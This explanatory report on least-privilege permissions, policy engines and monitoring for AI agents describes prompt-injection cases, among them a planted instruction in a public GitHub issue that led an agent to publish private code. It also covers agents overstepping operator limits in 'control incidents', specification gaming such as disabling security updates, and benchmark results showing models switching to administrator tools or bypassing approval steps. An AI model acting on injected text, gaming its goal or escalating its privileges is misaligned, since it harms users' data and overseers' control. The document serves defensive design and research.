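# Least-privilege access and continuous monitoring for AI agents

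## What an AI agent is permitted to do, and why limits on it matter

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent settling a billing dispute may search a mailbox, open a customer's record, issue a refund and write to the customer, with nobody approving the steps in between. A mistake by the agent can therefore lead to a wrong payment before anyone has checked its work.

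The harm an agent can do depends on how it behaves and what it can access. Developers, who build the model or agent, shape its behaviour through training, which works most of the time. The operator, who runs the agent in its own systems, can limit its access by ordinary engineering, using accounts, passwords and software rules. Least-privilege access means giving the agent only the access its task needs. Continuous monitoring means collecting and checking records of the agent's activity while it runs, quickly enough to intervene. An operator needs both because an agent can still do damage with the permissions it needs.

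### How an agent acts

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so the software around it supplies tools such as a mail client, a web browser, a command line or a connection to a payment system. Many of these tools hold credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove their identity to the systems they connect to. Attackers can steal such keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly, according to guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

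*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. In a typical design, the surrounding software sends the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the record and sends the record back. The model chooses its next action based on that record, so anything added to it can change what the agent does.

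In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. GitLab is a service where programmers keep code, and an issue is a numbered discussion of a bug or a task. The model first calls the browser tool to open the issue's page, and the tool returns the page's text, including anything other people have written there. The model then calls the tool again to type into the comment box and press the button. The browser sends the comment to GitLab's server with a session cookie, a token that the server issued when the user logged in. The server looks up whose cookie it is, confirms that this user may comment on the issue, and stores the comment. The updated page goes into the record, and the model writes its closing answer.

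GitLab's server checks the user's rights here, but it has no information about the task. The same cookie would also let the agent close the issue, or delete a whole code repository if the user is allowed to. The agent only needs to post one comment, but it has all of its user's access. A permission (or privilege) is an authorised operation on a particular resource, such as writing to one repository. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through its tools' credentials, and it is often much broader than the permissions somebody meant to give it.

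### Three principles from 1975

Computer scientists faced an earlier version of this problem when many people began to share one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for controlling who may use what. One of them is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper illustrates unequal authority with an airline, where a reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

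They claimed that the principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. They also argued that if few programs hold a privilege, an auditor has fewer programs to examine when someone misuses it.

Deny by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults", helps turn least privilege into something a machine can apply. Under this principle, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They argued that a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse it, which users soon report, while a faulty rule for blocking access tends to allow it, which goes unnoticed in normal use. For an agent, the principle means that the operator lists the tools and resources it may use, because a list of forbidden commands will eventually miss one.

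The other companion principle is to check every access, which the original calls "complete mediation". The system must identify the source of each request and check that it has authority to make it. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save effort by remembering an earlier answer, because the authority may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent with this fault. Its operator grants a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored approvals for sensitive account functions that should have needed a fresh check. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

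Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also thought fixed permissions were the easy case. When permissions can change, they noted that finding out whether a user named O'Hara could access file X means asking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change who has access, and whether O'Hara may change who may make that change. These questions are harder to settle for an agent, since one with a command line and a few credentials may be able to alter its own permissions.

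### Why an agent is harder to limit than a program

The developer of an Android app builds it for a fixed set of jobs and chooses its permissions from a list that the operating system's makers wrote. The user sees those permissions at installation, and an analyst can read the app's code to judge whether it needs, for example, access to the address book. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that no app developer has decided what an agent is for, and that there is no finished program to inspect. The permissions an agent needs depend on the request the user has just typed in plain language.

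A user's request to comment on GitLab issue 745 implies that the agent may open that issue and write in the comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, so its permissions should change. The operator's software could wipe the record and derive a new policy from the new request, which is secure but discards everything the agent had learned. Or it could keep the record and use it to derive the new policy, but the record includes text by strangers, and an attacker may have planted something there to influence the result.

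The request also leaves open which steps the agent should take. While summarising issue 745, the agent may discover that the issue depends on another one and decide to read that as well. A user who wanted a complete answer would be pleased. But the agent would have expanded its task because of something it read on a web page, and software that enforces the narrowest reading of the request would have to refuse.

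Operators cannot solve this just by telling the model to stay within bounds. A model may give different outputs for the same prompt, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a guard refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% it lets through. They suspect that it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

The more open-ended an agent's task, the harder it is to set its permissions in advance. When an agent files the same kind of report every night, its operator can describe the task beforehand, and a fixed list of permissions suits it nearly as well as it would suit an ordinary program. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. That is sound advice for today's tools, but it rules out much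 of what people want agents to do.

### Hijacking, mistakes and overstepping

An attacker can redirect an agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a malicious email might tell an agent that watches an inbox to download malware. Filtering out every outside instruction would stop agents from working properly, because they depend on some of them, such as the documentation they must follow to use a tool. An attack differs from useful guidance, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor ways of establishing an instruction's source.

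Prompt injection gets an attacker's instructions into an agent. Those instructions do damage because of an older problem, the "confused deputy", in which someone misuses a trusted program that has more rights than they do. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company's engineers had also given the compiler the right to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the file's name gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing information was lost.

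According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. He also noticed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. An agent that has behaved well for months can likewise go wrong when it receives one more credential.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a modern version of the confused deputy. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays discovery. An agent can also be misused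 without hidden text. In another of their scenarios, an insider openly asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access across the file system and does not distinguish between authorised and unauthorised requesters.

Agents also cause harm when no attacker is involved. They make mistakes, and the joint guidance lists misreading human intent as a common risk, especially when the task is ambiguous. A related failure is specification gaming, in which the agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to maximize a server's uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

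Finally, an agent may, without being told to, overstep limits its operator has set. Such incidents in 2025 and 2026 made this a practical concern, and US agencies have now given it a formal name.

### Control incidents and near-misses

US federal documents since autumn 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces in full, requires the change but keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so both terms cover the same technology. To match, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has renamed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

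In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if no outsider is harmed.

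A control near-miss is an event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one. Near-misses are worth recording because they can expose a weak control before it fails outright.

The definition excludes actions that result from a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately built into the model. These count as instructed because an adversary gave the instruction. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to an outside address. If it was following instructions injected through a web page, the operator has a cybersecurity incident. If it sent the list on its own initiative to finish its task, the operator has a control incident, and quite possibly a cybersecurity incident as well. The agencies identify a control incident by its source, which is the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a system or its information.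 Control incidents can also fall outside computer security, for instance when an agent moves physical machinery or money without authorisation.

Mistakes are harder to classify. An agent that deletes the wrong file from a folder it was free to edit causes harm but arguably compromises no limit. The agent that turned off security updates probably caused a control incident if its operator had a policy of installing them. If that policy was never written down, the word "implicit" leaves this open to argument. An organisation can therefore report no control incidents in a year when attackers hijacked its agents twice and another agent wiped a database by mistake, so readers need to know what the organisation counted.

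The cause of a harmful action matters for reporting and repair, but much less for setting limits. An agent that cannot delete firewall logs will leave them intact whether an insider asked for the deletion, the agent misread a request, or the logs stood in the way of its goal. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend limiting an agent's access to the information, systems and tools its intended tasks require. They list clear instructions about scope as a separate practice and tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A restriction that exists only in a prompt or a policy document gives little protection against such an agent.

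Even tight permissions don't remove all risk, because the GitLab agent that can write in only one comment box can still write the wrong thing there.

### The order of the work

Before the agent runs, the operator chooses the small set of permissions it will hold by default. Software outside the model then has to enforce those permissions on each tool call. Some tasks will turn out to need more, and the operator can widen the agent's access for a limited time while a person or a monitoring system watches how the agent uses it. Monitoring continues throughout, but it is of little use unless the operator can also stop the agent and withdraw its credentials, which takes preparation before anything goes wrong. After an attack or a control incident, the operator shares what it learned with developers, governments and other operators, since this can protect others. Audits come last and recur at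 intervals. In an audit, someone who does not run the system examines it and its records, and checks whether the operator carried out the earlier steps.

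## Choosing the permissions an agent starts with

An operator chooses an agent's starting permissions by finding out what the agent can already reach, deciding whose identity it will use, and removing any access its usual tasks do not need. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, advises operators to give an agent the minimum privileges its task requires and to define each one as narrowly as possible. It gives little detail on how to find that minimum, which is most of the difficulty.

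### Listing agents, credentials and what they reach

The inventory covers every agent, including sub-agents that a main agent can start for part of a job, and every tool each one can call. For each tool, the operator records which credentials it holds, who issued them, what they permit and when they expire. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping a registry that ties each agent to an approved role, and comparing it from time to time with the agents that are running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry.

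A registry shows only what people meant to grant. For effective authority, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, count every pairing of an operation and a resource that the agent can bring about, whether directly or through a credential or tool server. (A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents and often keeps keys of its own.) An operator can work this out in rounds:

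1. Write down everything the agent's known credentials permit.
2. Look for further credentials among the things it can now read or use, such as a key in a configuration file or a token that a tool server has kept.
3. Add what those credentials permit, and repeat until a round adds nothing.

The list should include permissions to approve requests or change access rules. An agent that cannot open the payroll file may still be able to approve another agent's access to it. Parisel (2026) calls this gatekeeping in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* and warns that an ordinary permission review can miss it.

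A command-line tool can make limits on an agent's other tools almost irrelevant. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) builds its experiments on Pi, an open-source toolkit that gives a coding agent four built-in tools for reading files, writing files, editing files, and running commands. Removing the writing and editing tools does little to stop the agent from changing files, because it can still change them by running commands.

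Operators will probably find a lot of access that nobody uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. An agent that inherits such an account also gets its excess permissions.

### The agent's own identity or the user's

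An agent can log in to a service as itself or as the user it is working for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, with its own identity and cryptographic keys. Logs then show which agent acted, and the operator can cut off the agent without locking out a person. A separate identity also suits jobs that run overnight with no user present. Microsoft's *Least Privilege for AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that an agent without a managed identity and role-based permissions can read or change data beyond what anyone intended. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells identity-management software, but the agencies reached the same view without that interest.

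When several people share an agent that has its own account, that account needs enough access to serve all of them. A junior employee can then use the agent to get a file he could not open himself, which is the confused deputy problem again. Having the agent borrow the identity of whoever is using it avoids this. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes "on-behalf-of" tokens, which pass on a user's authority without exceeding it, so the junior employee gets no more access through the agent than he has on his own. But the agent then has all of its user's access, which for a system administrator's assistant may cover the whole company.

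Operators can have each request carry both identities and allow only what both permit. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain that both checks are needed because an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use, and a user may ask for something the operator prohibits. The agent should therefore hold only the permissions that the user has, the operator allows for that agent, and the task requires. Checking both identities enforces the first two limits but not the third, which is harder to enforce.

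### Narrowing access at five levels

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The user logs in with a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope (a named bundle of permissions). This gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, on every repository the user can access. But to summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two read-only tools on that repository.

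The operator can close this gap at five levels.

| Level | What the operator decides | Setting for the issue summary |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can see and call | Two tools for reading issues |
| Current step | Whether this step needs the tool | Both tools while collecting issues, neither while writing the summary |
| Arguments | What the agent may use the tool on | One named repository |
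| Returned data | How much the tool sends back | The title and text of open issues |
| Sub-agents | What a helper receives | At most the same two tools on the same repository |

Many operators may stop at the first row because their software does. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call. An agent with only the two reading tools could therefore still read issues in any repository its token covers. The simplest fix is to replace the token with a fine-grained GitHub token that allows only reading in a single repository. GitHub's servers then refuse any other request made with it, even if the agent's software fails. Parkinson and colleagues judge that such a token would have prevented an attack reported in 2025, in which an instruction planted in a public repository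 led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

Choosing permissions step by step is harder, because something has to judge what each step requires. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) audit an agent's tools before it runs, then show it only the tools the current step needs. They count insufficient permissions as a failure, as well as excessive ones, because an agent cannot finish a task without the tools it needs.

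Operators can easily overlook how much data a service returns to an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the user who asked. Google Calendar has a scope that reveals only when people are free or busy, which is enough for finding a time to meet. If a service has no such scope, the operator's software can remove unneeded fields before the data reaches the model. For GitHub issues, this also reduces the amount of text from strangers that reaches the model, which leaves fewer opportunities for prompt injection.

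Sub-agents should receive fewer permissions than their parent, or at most the same ones. In CapScope, the system described in *Authority Is Not a String*, an agent that requests a sub-agent must state its role, subtask and requested permissions. The surrounding software holds the maximum set of permissions for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive permissions only from that set. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, or from starting an unapproved delegation that has no expiry time and no record of who granted what.

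A set of permissions this narrow suits only one task. If the same user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, the read-only token is not enough. The operator can prepare a separate set for each common kind of task or widen access temporarily under supervision.

### Whether agents leave unneeded tools alone

It would be easier to leave all 40 tools in place and tell the model to use the least powerful one that will do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how models behave when they have that choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the task.

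The low-privilege tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the agent has up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege tool that was sufficient for the task. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rates, at 64.9% and 55.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

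The better models lapsed mostly after something had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 scenarios it switched to a high-privilege tool after trying one low-privilege tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. Across most models, the most common lapses were using administrator rights and bypassing a validation or approval step. Infrastructure tasks, where a powerful command can do a great deal of damage, had some of the highest lapse rates.

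General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, its score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Instructions in the prompt also reduced the rate, but by less once the low-privilege tools began to fail.

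A follow-up by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on the 544 scenarios with each tool labelled with its privilege class and a cost. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce them. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to high-privilege tools until the agent had tried the standard ones. Combining labels with an instruction worked best, but even in the strongest configuration, agents completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

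These rates are good evidence against relying on the model's restraint when an operator can prevent the use of a tool by removing it. They do not predict how often a deployed agent will overreach, because in the benchmark a weaker tool is always sufficient and faults are routine. An engineer facing repeated errors might also switch to a stronger tool.

### Combinations and the rule of two

Reviewing permissions one by one misses some of the most dangerous combinations. Reading public issues or the user's private code is harmless on its own, and opening a pull request, which proposes a change to a repository, is routine. But an agent that can do all three may follow an instruction planted in an issue and publish the private code in a pull request.

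Meta published the "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, an agent may have at most two of the following in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison had earlier called a similar combination the "lethal trifecta".

An ordinary email assistant breaks the rule by design because it reads messages from strangers, has access to a private mailbox and can send mail. To comply, the operator has to restrict one of these abilities, for example by having the agent write drafts that a person sends.

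Withdrawing a permission does not undo the combination. Once an agent has read private code, the code stays in its context, the text the model works from, even if the agent can no longer open the repository. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose counting every permission the agent has held since its session began, and passing that history on to any sub-agents. Starting a new session helps only if the operator discards the old context and the new session does not get the same access again.

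The rule hinders some legitimate work. For example, a developer who wants an agent to move private code into a public repository needs either an exception from the owner or a hand-off in which something trusted cleans the material first. The rule also relies on the vague term "sensitive" and on correct labels. A tool wrongly marked as having no outside channel will pass the check.

Two of the three can also be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads strangers' text and can write to a repository can delete the repository even if it has no access to secrets. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues forbid some operations outright in their example, including deletion and administrative changes.

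### When splitting the work helps

An operator can keep dangerous permissions apart by dividing a job between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them, and suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". Suppose one agent reads emails from strangers and has no other access. It passes a date and a meeting length to a second agent, which can write to the calendar but never sees the emails. An instruction hidden in an email cannot reach the second agent if the fields passed to it accept only a date and a length.

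If the first agent passes on a written summary instead, the split may achieve nothing, because the summary can contain the instruction. The agents might also share a folder that one can write to and the other can read. Parisel proposes finding such links from the configuration alone. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second can read. He treats any message channel as running both ways, since a reply can carry an injected instruction back to the sender.

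He then scores the links by how far they reach across the organisation. The distance between two actions is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2. With F at 1, two resources whose smallest shared unit is the whole company (D = 0) are 1/2 apart, and two in the same department (D = 1) are 1/8 apart. If an agent in finance can influence one in engineering, that link therefore scores higher than a link between two agents in finance. The operator sets a threshold, and links that score at or above it need attention.

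The method is theoretical, with a worked example, and Parisel does not claim that an attacker could exploit every link it finds. It will probably flag many harmless links in a company whose agents all talk to each other. It is useful for showing which splits exist only on the organisation chart.

### Ways to find the minimal set

The permissions a task needs depend on how the agent chooses to do it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can send them to a hosted service if it has permission to disclose them to another party. Finding the smallest set of permissions therefore requires choosing a plan first, or at least limiting which plans are acceptable.

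**Written by a person.** An administrator or developer lists the permitted actions and resources in advance. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses a reviewed list for each task in its experiments, and the model cannot write or expand it. This method is the easiest to audit and suits tasks that repeat. However, writing the lists takes expertise, and people tend to grant more access than the task needs.

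*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined nine connectors, the components that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found that six requested more permissions than their advertised tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations but needed only 32. The 50 included changing and deleting emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files, which it did not need. The vendors may have corrected these problems since.

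**Inferred by a model.** A language model reads the task and proposes the permissions. This can handle requests nobody foresaw, but a planted instruction can influence the proposal. CapScope reduces that risk by having the model propose permissions before the agent sees any repository text or tool output.

Zhu and colleagues tested models on a simpler version of this job. They generated artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom. They gave each model the plan of operations and a list of which scopes allow which operation, and asked for the least-privileged scopes that would cover the plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best answer 70% to 83% of the time. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so 20% to 34% of the time.

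The three proprietary models mostly erred by granting too much access. When a plan spanned several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose allowed an average of 1.12 times as many operations as the minimum, and those Qwen3-30B chose allowed 2.19 times as many. The proprietary models rarely chose scopes too narrow to carry out the plan, except for Outlook and Outlook Calendar when a plan had several operations. The scope names in those applications are misleading. For example, "Mail.ReadWrite" appears to include everything in "Mail.Read" but does not. The models were given the plan, so the test shows how well they translate operations into scopes. Choosing scopes from a user's loosely worded request is likely to be harder.

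**Computed from definitions.** Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope, which calculates the permissions an agent needs instead of relying on the model's judgement. It uses the permission scopes that services publish for OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one application to act in another without sharing a password. MiniScope starts with no permissions. For each request, the agent submits a plan, and the software considers the sets of scopes that cover every operation in it. It adds up the number of operations each scope allows and chooses the set with the lowest total. The user then approves or refuses any scopes the agent does not yet hold.

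Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation in a plan can grant more access than choosing one broader scope that covers several of them. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one branch of its scopes. Suppose scope P allows five operations, including the first in the plan, and scope Q allows five others, including the second. Together they allow ten operations, while a scope R that covers both planned operations might allow only eight. MiniScope chooses the scopes by solving an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which each scope is either in or out. The calculation and the checks on each call added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

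Zhu and colleagues counted any departure from MiniScope's own answer as an error, so their test cannot reveal MiniScope's errors. One weakness is that MiniScope ranks scopes by how many kinds of operation they allow, without considering how much private data each operation reaches. It therefore ranks Google Calendar's scope for reading only public events as broader than its scope for reading events in general, because the public-only scope allows more kinds of operation.

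MiniScope also computes the minimum permissions for whatever plan the agent submits. If an email tells the agent to delete messages and the agent adds this to its plan, MiniScope will ask the user to approve the smallest scope that permits deletion. An alert user will refuse, but people who see many prompts may stop reading them. In a simulated three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests led to a confirmation prompt, depending on the type of user. A hijacked agent can also misuse a scope it already holds, for instance by sending a Slack message to the wrong person.

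There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's developers do not discuss whether its answer is unique, and that ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege. Read access to fifty repositories and write access to one are hard to rank, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

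*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which would eliminate general scopes. Under OAuth, an application receives standing permission to perform a type of operation. PAuth treats the agent as untrusted and derives permission for the particular task from the user's own words. Everyday language is ambiguous, but *Beyond OAuth* argues that the approach is still plausible. It compares PAuth to smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, where one user's call can pass through several programs without a general grant of access at each boundary. However, smart contracts are written in code, whereas a request to "tidy up the repository" still needs someone to define what counts as tidy.

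Operators can also consult records of past use. Parkinson and colleagues note that cloud providers already suggest removing permissions that nobody has used for some time. Records are a good guide to which permissions an agent can do without. They are less reliable for identifying the ones it needs, because ToolPrivBench's results suggest that many agents use powerful tools unnecessarily, and those tools will look essential in the logs.

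The methods work better in combination. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a fixed ceiling for each role, a classifier that narrows access to the task at hand, and a list of forbidden combinations. If the classifier grants too much access, the ceiling limits the excess. Before deployment, an operator can run typical tasks and count both the legitimate actions the system refused and the permitted operations that no task used. A test that reports only one of these counts is easy to pass. For example, an agent with no permissions would have no unused ones, even though it could not do its tasks.

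### Whether to keep agents to low-risk work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue for keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say that standards and security tools for agents are immature, that current tests only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The research on permissions supports their caution. If a developer's own connectors request too many permissions and models escalate when a tool fails, an operator can easily be wrong about what an agent can do, and that mistake does less harm on low-risk tasks.

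The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is hard to follow strictly. The agencies themselves say that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. The guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and separate domains for high-risk agents, which would hardly be necessary if everyone followed that advice.

Risk depends as much on access as on the task. Summarising GitHub issues is fairly safe when the agent has only two read-only tools on one repository, but an agent doing the same task with a classic token published its user's private code. An organisation that approves tasks by their description, without working out the agent's effective authority, would have approved that task because it sounds safe.

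The guidance is more useful on phased deployment, where it recommends starting with restricted access and expanding it or rolling it back as evaluation results come in. Low-risk work is a sensible place to begin, provided the operator has checked what the agent can access while doing it.

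## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Prompt instructions and training can make a forbidden action less likely, but they can't rule it out. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model trained never to do something may still do it, with a probability that depends on its input, including any text an attacker has planted there.

The operator therefore needs a policy engine, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call according to written rules. Its decisions do not depend on the text that led the model to make the call.

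The engine also has to be out of the agent's reach. If it runs on the same machine and under the same account as a coding agent with a command line, the agent could edit the rules, stop the engine, or find the GitHub token and contact GitHub directly. To prevent this, the operator can run the engine under a separate account, store its rules where the agent cannot edit them, and give the token to the engine instead of the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that keep credentials away from the agent. MiniScope makes requests on the agent's behalf without showing it a reusable credential. In SUDP, a separate program holds the secrets and carries out only the operation the user approved.

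### One tool call through a policy engine

Take the GitHub assistant that summarises the open issues in one repository. Its operator also wants it to be able to comment on issue 745, but only after a person has seen the comment. The rules might look like this:

```
agent: issue-assistant

forbid  delete_repository, change_access    always
allow   list_issues, read_issue             if repository = "acme/website"
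ask     add_comment                         if repository = "acme/website"

and issue = 745
refuse  everything else
record  every call and every decision
```

Now suppose a stranger has planted an instruction in one of the issues, and the model responds by trying to read an issue in a private repository, "acme/payroll". The engine handles the call in five steps:

1. **Identify the agent.** The engine checks the agent's own credential and finds out which user it is working for. It ignores any name the model has written in the call, because the model could write any name.
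2. **Look up the rule.** It finds the rules for this agent and this tool. The assistant may use `read_issue`, so the call passes this step.
3. **Inspect the arguments.** The rule allows only "acme/website", and the call names "acme/payroll".
4. **Allow, refuse or escalate.** The engine refuses and returns an error message, so the assistant can go on with its summary. If the call had been a comment on issue 745, the engine would have held it and asked a person.
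5. **Record.** It logs the agent, the user, the arguments, the decision and the rule behind it.

An engine that checked only the tool's name would have let this call through. When the engine allows a call, it must pass on exactly the arguments it checked, and the name in the call must still refer to the same object when the service acts on it. Zhou and Zhang cite ZTAC, a system that works out which object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow it, then checks again when the object is used.

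### Rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a policy engine of this kind. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule matches. After a refusal it can stop the agent or ask the user, but by default it returns an error message that gives the reason and tells the agent to continue the task another way.

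Progent has a language model draft the rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. The model then proposes changes as the agent gets more information. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model proposes restricting posts to that account.

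Progent accepts the restriction on Slack posts automatically but requires approval to add the new tools. It accepts a new policy automatically only if that policy allows no tool call that the old one would have refused. To check this, it uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

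Suppose one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The instruction may fool the model that drafts the rules, but that model can only request permission to send email, which an approver must grant. Shi and colleagues call this property "monotonic confinement". It protects the inbox only if the approver rejects the request, and Progent has a setting that automatically approves every request to expand permissions. In the researchers' tests, 6% of policy updates expanded permissions, so a person would have had few requests to review.

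### Permissions on calendars, files and web pages

A rule that restricts a call's arguments works well when the argument is a repository name. Such rules are more awkward for calendars, because one call may cover a day and another six weeks. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets each application arrange its data in a hierarchy. A calendar might divide years into months and months into days. Each permission allows an action on part of the hierarchy, such as reading July 2026, and permission for a year covers every month in it.

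When an agent calls the calendar, a function supplied by the application translates the call into the permissions the call requires. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent holds and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent requests events in July and August but may read only July, the August permission remains, so AC4A blocks the call and shows the user which permission was missing.

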